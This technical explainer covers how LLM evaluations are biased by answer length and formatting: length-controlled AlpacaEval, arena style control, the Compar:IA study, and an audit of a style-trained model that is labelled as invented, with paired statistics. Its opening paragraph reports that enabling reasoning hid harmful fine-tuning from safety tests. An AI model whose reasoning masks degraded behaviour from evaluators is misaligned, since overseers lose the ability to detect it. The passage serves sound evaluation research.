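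Models that can reason before answering need testing with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan trained one on medical advice with an increasing share of harmful examples. With reasoning on, its answers to safety questions looked normal until 90% of the examples were harmful, but with reasoning off they changed steadily. Kaplan didn't test for changes in style or loss of knowledge, but reasoning could hide those too.

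### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(a+\phi\tanh\big(\tfrac{\ell-\ell_0}{s}\big)+d_x\Big)$$

Here $a$ measures the model's general advantage over the baseline, and $d_x$ adjusts that advantage for instruction $x$. The answer lengths are $\ell$ and $\ell_0$, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi$ is the fitted effect of length. Because tanh levels off, very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. The controlled rate is the predicted chance of winning with the length term set to zero, averaged over the instructions. For example, if $a+d_x$ is 0 and the length term is 0.5, setting the length term to zero lowers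 the predicted chance of winning from 62% to 50%.

Controlling for length makes the win rate harder to inflate with long answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked a GPT-4 model for concise or verbose answers, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised the win rate's rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena, measured across models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

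Correcting for length can also hide real differences in quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared raw and length-controlled automatic win rates with human judgments of two sets of GPT-4 answers, and in both cases the raw rate was much closer to the human one. For concise answers, the human win rate was 10.8%, the raw rate 16.0% and the length-controlled rate 35.2%. People evidently thought the short answers had left out something useful. For answers prompted for higher quality, the human rate was 66.7%, the raw rate 70.2% and the length-controlled rate 49.4%.

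Developers can also game the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only strong answers about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to length, so the corrected win rate was 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient $\phi$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still over three times the raw rate.

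### Style control in arenas

An arena shows a user two anonymous answers, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to that model for Chatbot Arena:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(q_A-q_B+\gamma\cdot z\big)$$

The two models' ratings are $q_A$ and $q_B$. The vector $z$ contains the differences between their answers in length, headers, bold type and lists, each divided by the two answers' total and then standardized. The regression estimates the weights $\gamma$ together with the ratings. Length had a weight of 0.249, so an increase of one standard deviation in the length difference multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.28. The other three weights were between 0.019 and 0.031. When the regression controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

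Style control has been the default on this leaderboard, now called Arena, since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). The style weights don't necessarily carry over to other settings. *RSI Arena* estimated the length weight at 0.169 in one stage of voting, with an interval that included zero, and at 0.394 in the other. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds emoji and emotional tone to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, so a model trained for warmth could gain votes without becoming more accurate.

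Controlling for style also requires an assumption about quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers comparisons in which every answer has its own unknown quality. If long answers win more often, the results can't show whether they are better or the judge is biased toward length. Raising the estimated quality of all long answers and lowering the estimated length bias by the same amount leaves every predicted result unchanged, so more comparisons don't help. An arena can estimate style weights because it gives each model a single rating while that model's style varies between answers. This assumes that a model's longer answers aren't also its better ones.

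Before trusting a judge's win rates, a developer can test the judge by presenting the same content in two styles, as Xu and colleagues suggest. In such a test, GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate version to the simpler one and the formatted version to the unformatted one, though judges penalized obvious filler. Developers can also use a small set of trusted human labels to check whether a correction helps.

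### Formatting in the French Compar:IA arena

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied style control to Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Their main analysis covered 137,113 votes on 116 models. A model's average use of bold type, lists and headers correlated with its rating at 0.60 before style control and 0.46 after it.

The drop may occur because voters favor formatted answers regardless of content, in which case the correction removes a bias. It may also occur because stronger models organize their answers better, in which case the correction removes part of their quality. The ratings and the correction come from the same votes, so these data can't distinguish between these explanations.

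Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings, with and without a correction for formatting, with seven capability benchmarks that don't use votes. The corrected ranking correlated slightly less with all seven, although none of the differences was statistically clear. Its correlation with the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 0.703, compared with 0.717 for the uncorrected ranking. Also correcting for length and language moved 36 models by at least ten places and lowered that correlation to 0.635.

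The association between bold type and votes also depended on conversation length. One standard deviation more bold type was associated with 30% higher odds of winning after a single user message, but only 7% higher odds in longer conversations. Users chose whether to continue, so this doesn't prove that longer conversations make people care less about formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and controlled rankings together. Developers should likewise report both raw and controlled win rates, because the gap shows how much the result depends on style, though not which rate is right.

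### An invented audit

Suppose a developer uses DPO to make a baking assistant friendlier (all numbers here are invented). In a sample of 400 training pairs, 65% differ only in style, chosen responses are on average 38 words longer than rejected ones, and a style classifier correctly predicts 81% of the labels. After training, the developer tests three models.

| Invented result | Starting model | Same-data control | Style-trained model |
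|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over starting model, 500 prompts | – | 51% | 58% |
| Correct answers out of 1,000 | 820 | 815 | 790 |
| Checklist facts covered | 74% | 74% | 69% |
| Mean stated confidence | 84% | 84% | 88% |
| Mean words per answer | 120 | 122 | 165 |

The judge clearly prefers the style-trained model's answers, with a 95% interval of 53.7% to 62.3% for their win rate. But these answers are longer, sound more confident, cover less and contain more errors.

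All three models answered the same 1,000 questions, so the developer can compare them question by question, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. The style-trained model got 50 questions wrong that the starting model got right, and 20 right that the starting model got wrong. The change is −3 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.07-0.03^2}{1000}}\approx0.0083$$

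where 0.07 is the share of questions on which the models differed. The 95% interval is −4.6 to −1.4 points. Treating the scores as independent would give −6.5 to +0.5, and the developer might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

Comparison with the control suggests that the new style caused most of the loss. If the style-trained model misses 45 questions that the control answers correctly, and correctly answers 20 that the control misses, the difference is −2.5 points, with an interval of −4.1 to −0.9.

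To plan a test that can detect a 2-point loss, the developer uses Miller's formula:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2}$$

The loss to detect is $\delta=0.02$, and $v$ is the variance of the paired differences. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the loss. If the models again differ on 7% of questions, $v=0.07-0.02^2=0.0696$ and the test needs about 1,365 questions. The test with 1,000 questions would then miss a true 2-point loss about a third of the time. If the models differ on 15% of questions, the test needs about 2,930. Without pairing, it would need about 6,000.

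These numbers assume independent questions, so six paraphrases of one question don't count as six questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles grouped questions and sample sizes, and corrects for making several comparisons.

Reports of "no significant change" should include the confidence interval. A measured change of −0.5 points with a margin of error of 1.6 is still compatible with a loss of 2.1 points.

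### First remedies

The remedies below are starting points, and each calls for a new round of tests.

| Warning sign | First remedy |
|---|---|
| Most pairs differ only in style, and the style is the goal | Try SFT on the chosen responses before DPO |
| Style predicts the label, and the style is not the goal | Add equally good pairs with random labels |
| Chosen responses are consistently longer | Balance the lengths in the data before adding a penalty |
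| Chosen log-probability falls and samples get worse | Lower the learning rate and filter out pairs with high CHES scores |
| Margin grows while samples get worse | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Samples repeat themselves or don't stop | Stop the run and check how the loss treats the end-of-text marker |
| Accuracy falls in both the style-trained model and the control | Change the training data or train for less time |
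| Accuracy falls only in the style-trained model | Use the style only on prompts that suit it |
| Precision rises but coverage falls | Add pairs that reward complete answers |
| Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't | Weaken any length penalty and add correct answers with suitable hedges |
| Variety falls among correct answers | Use training answers from more varied sources |
| Raw win rate rises but the length-controlled rate doesn't | Ask people to compare the same content in both styles |
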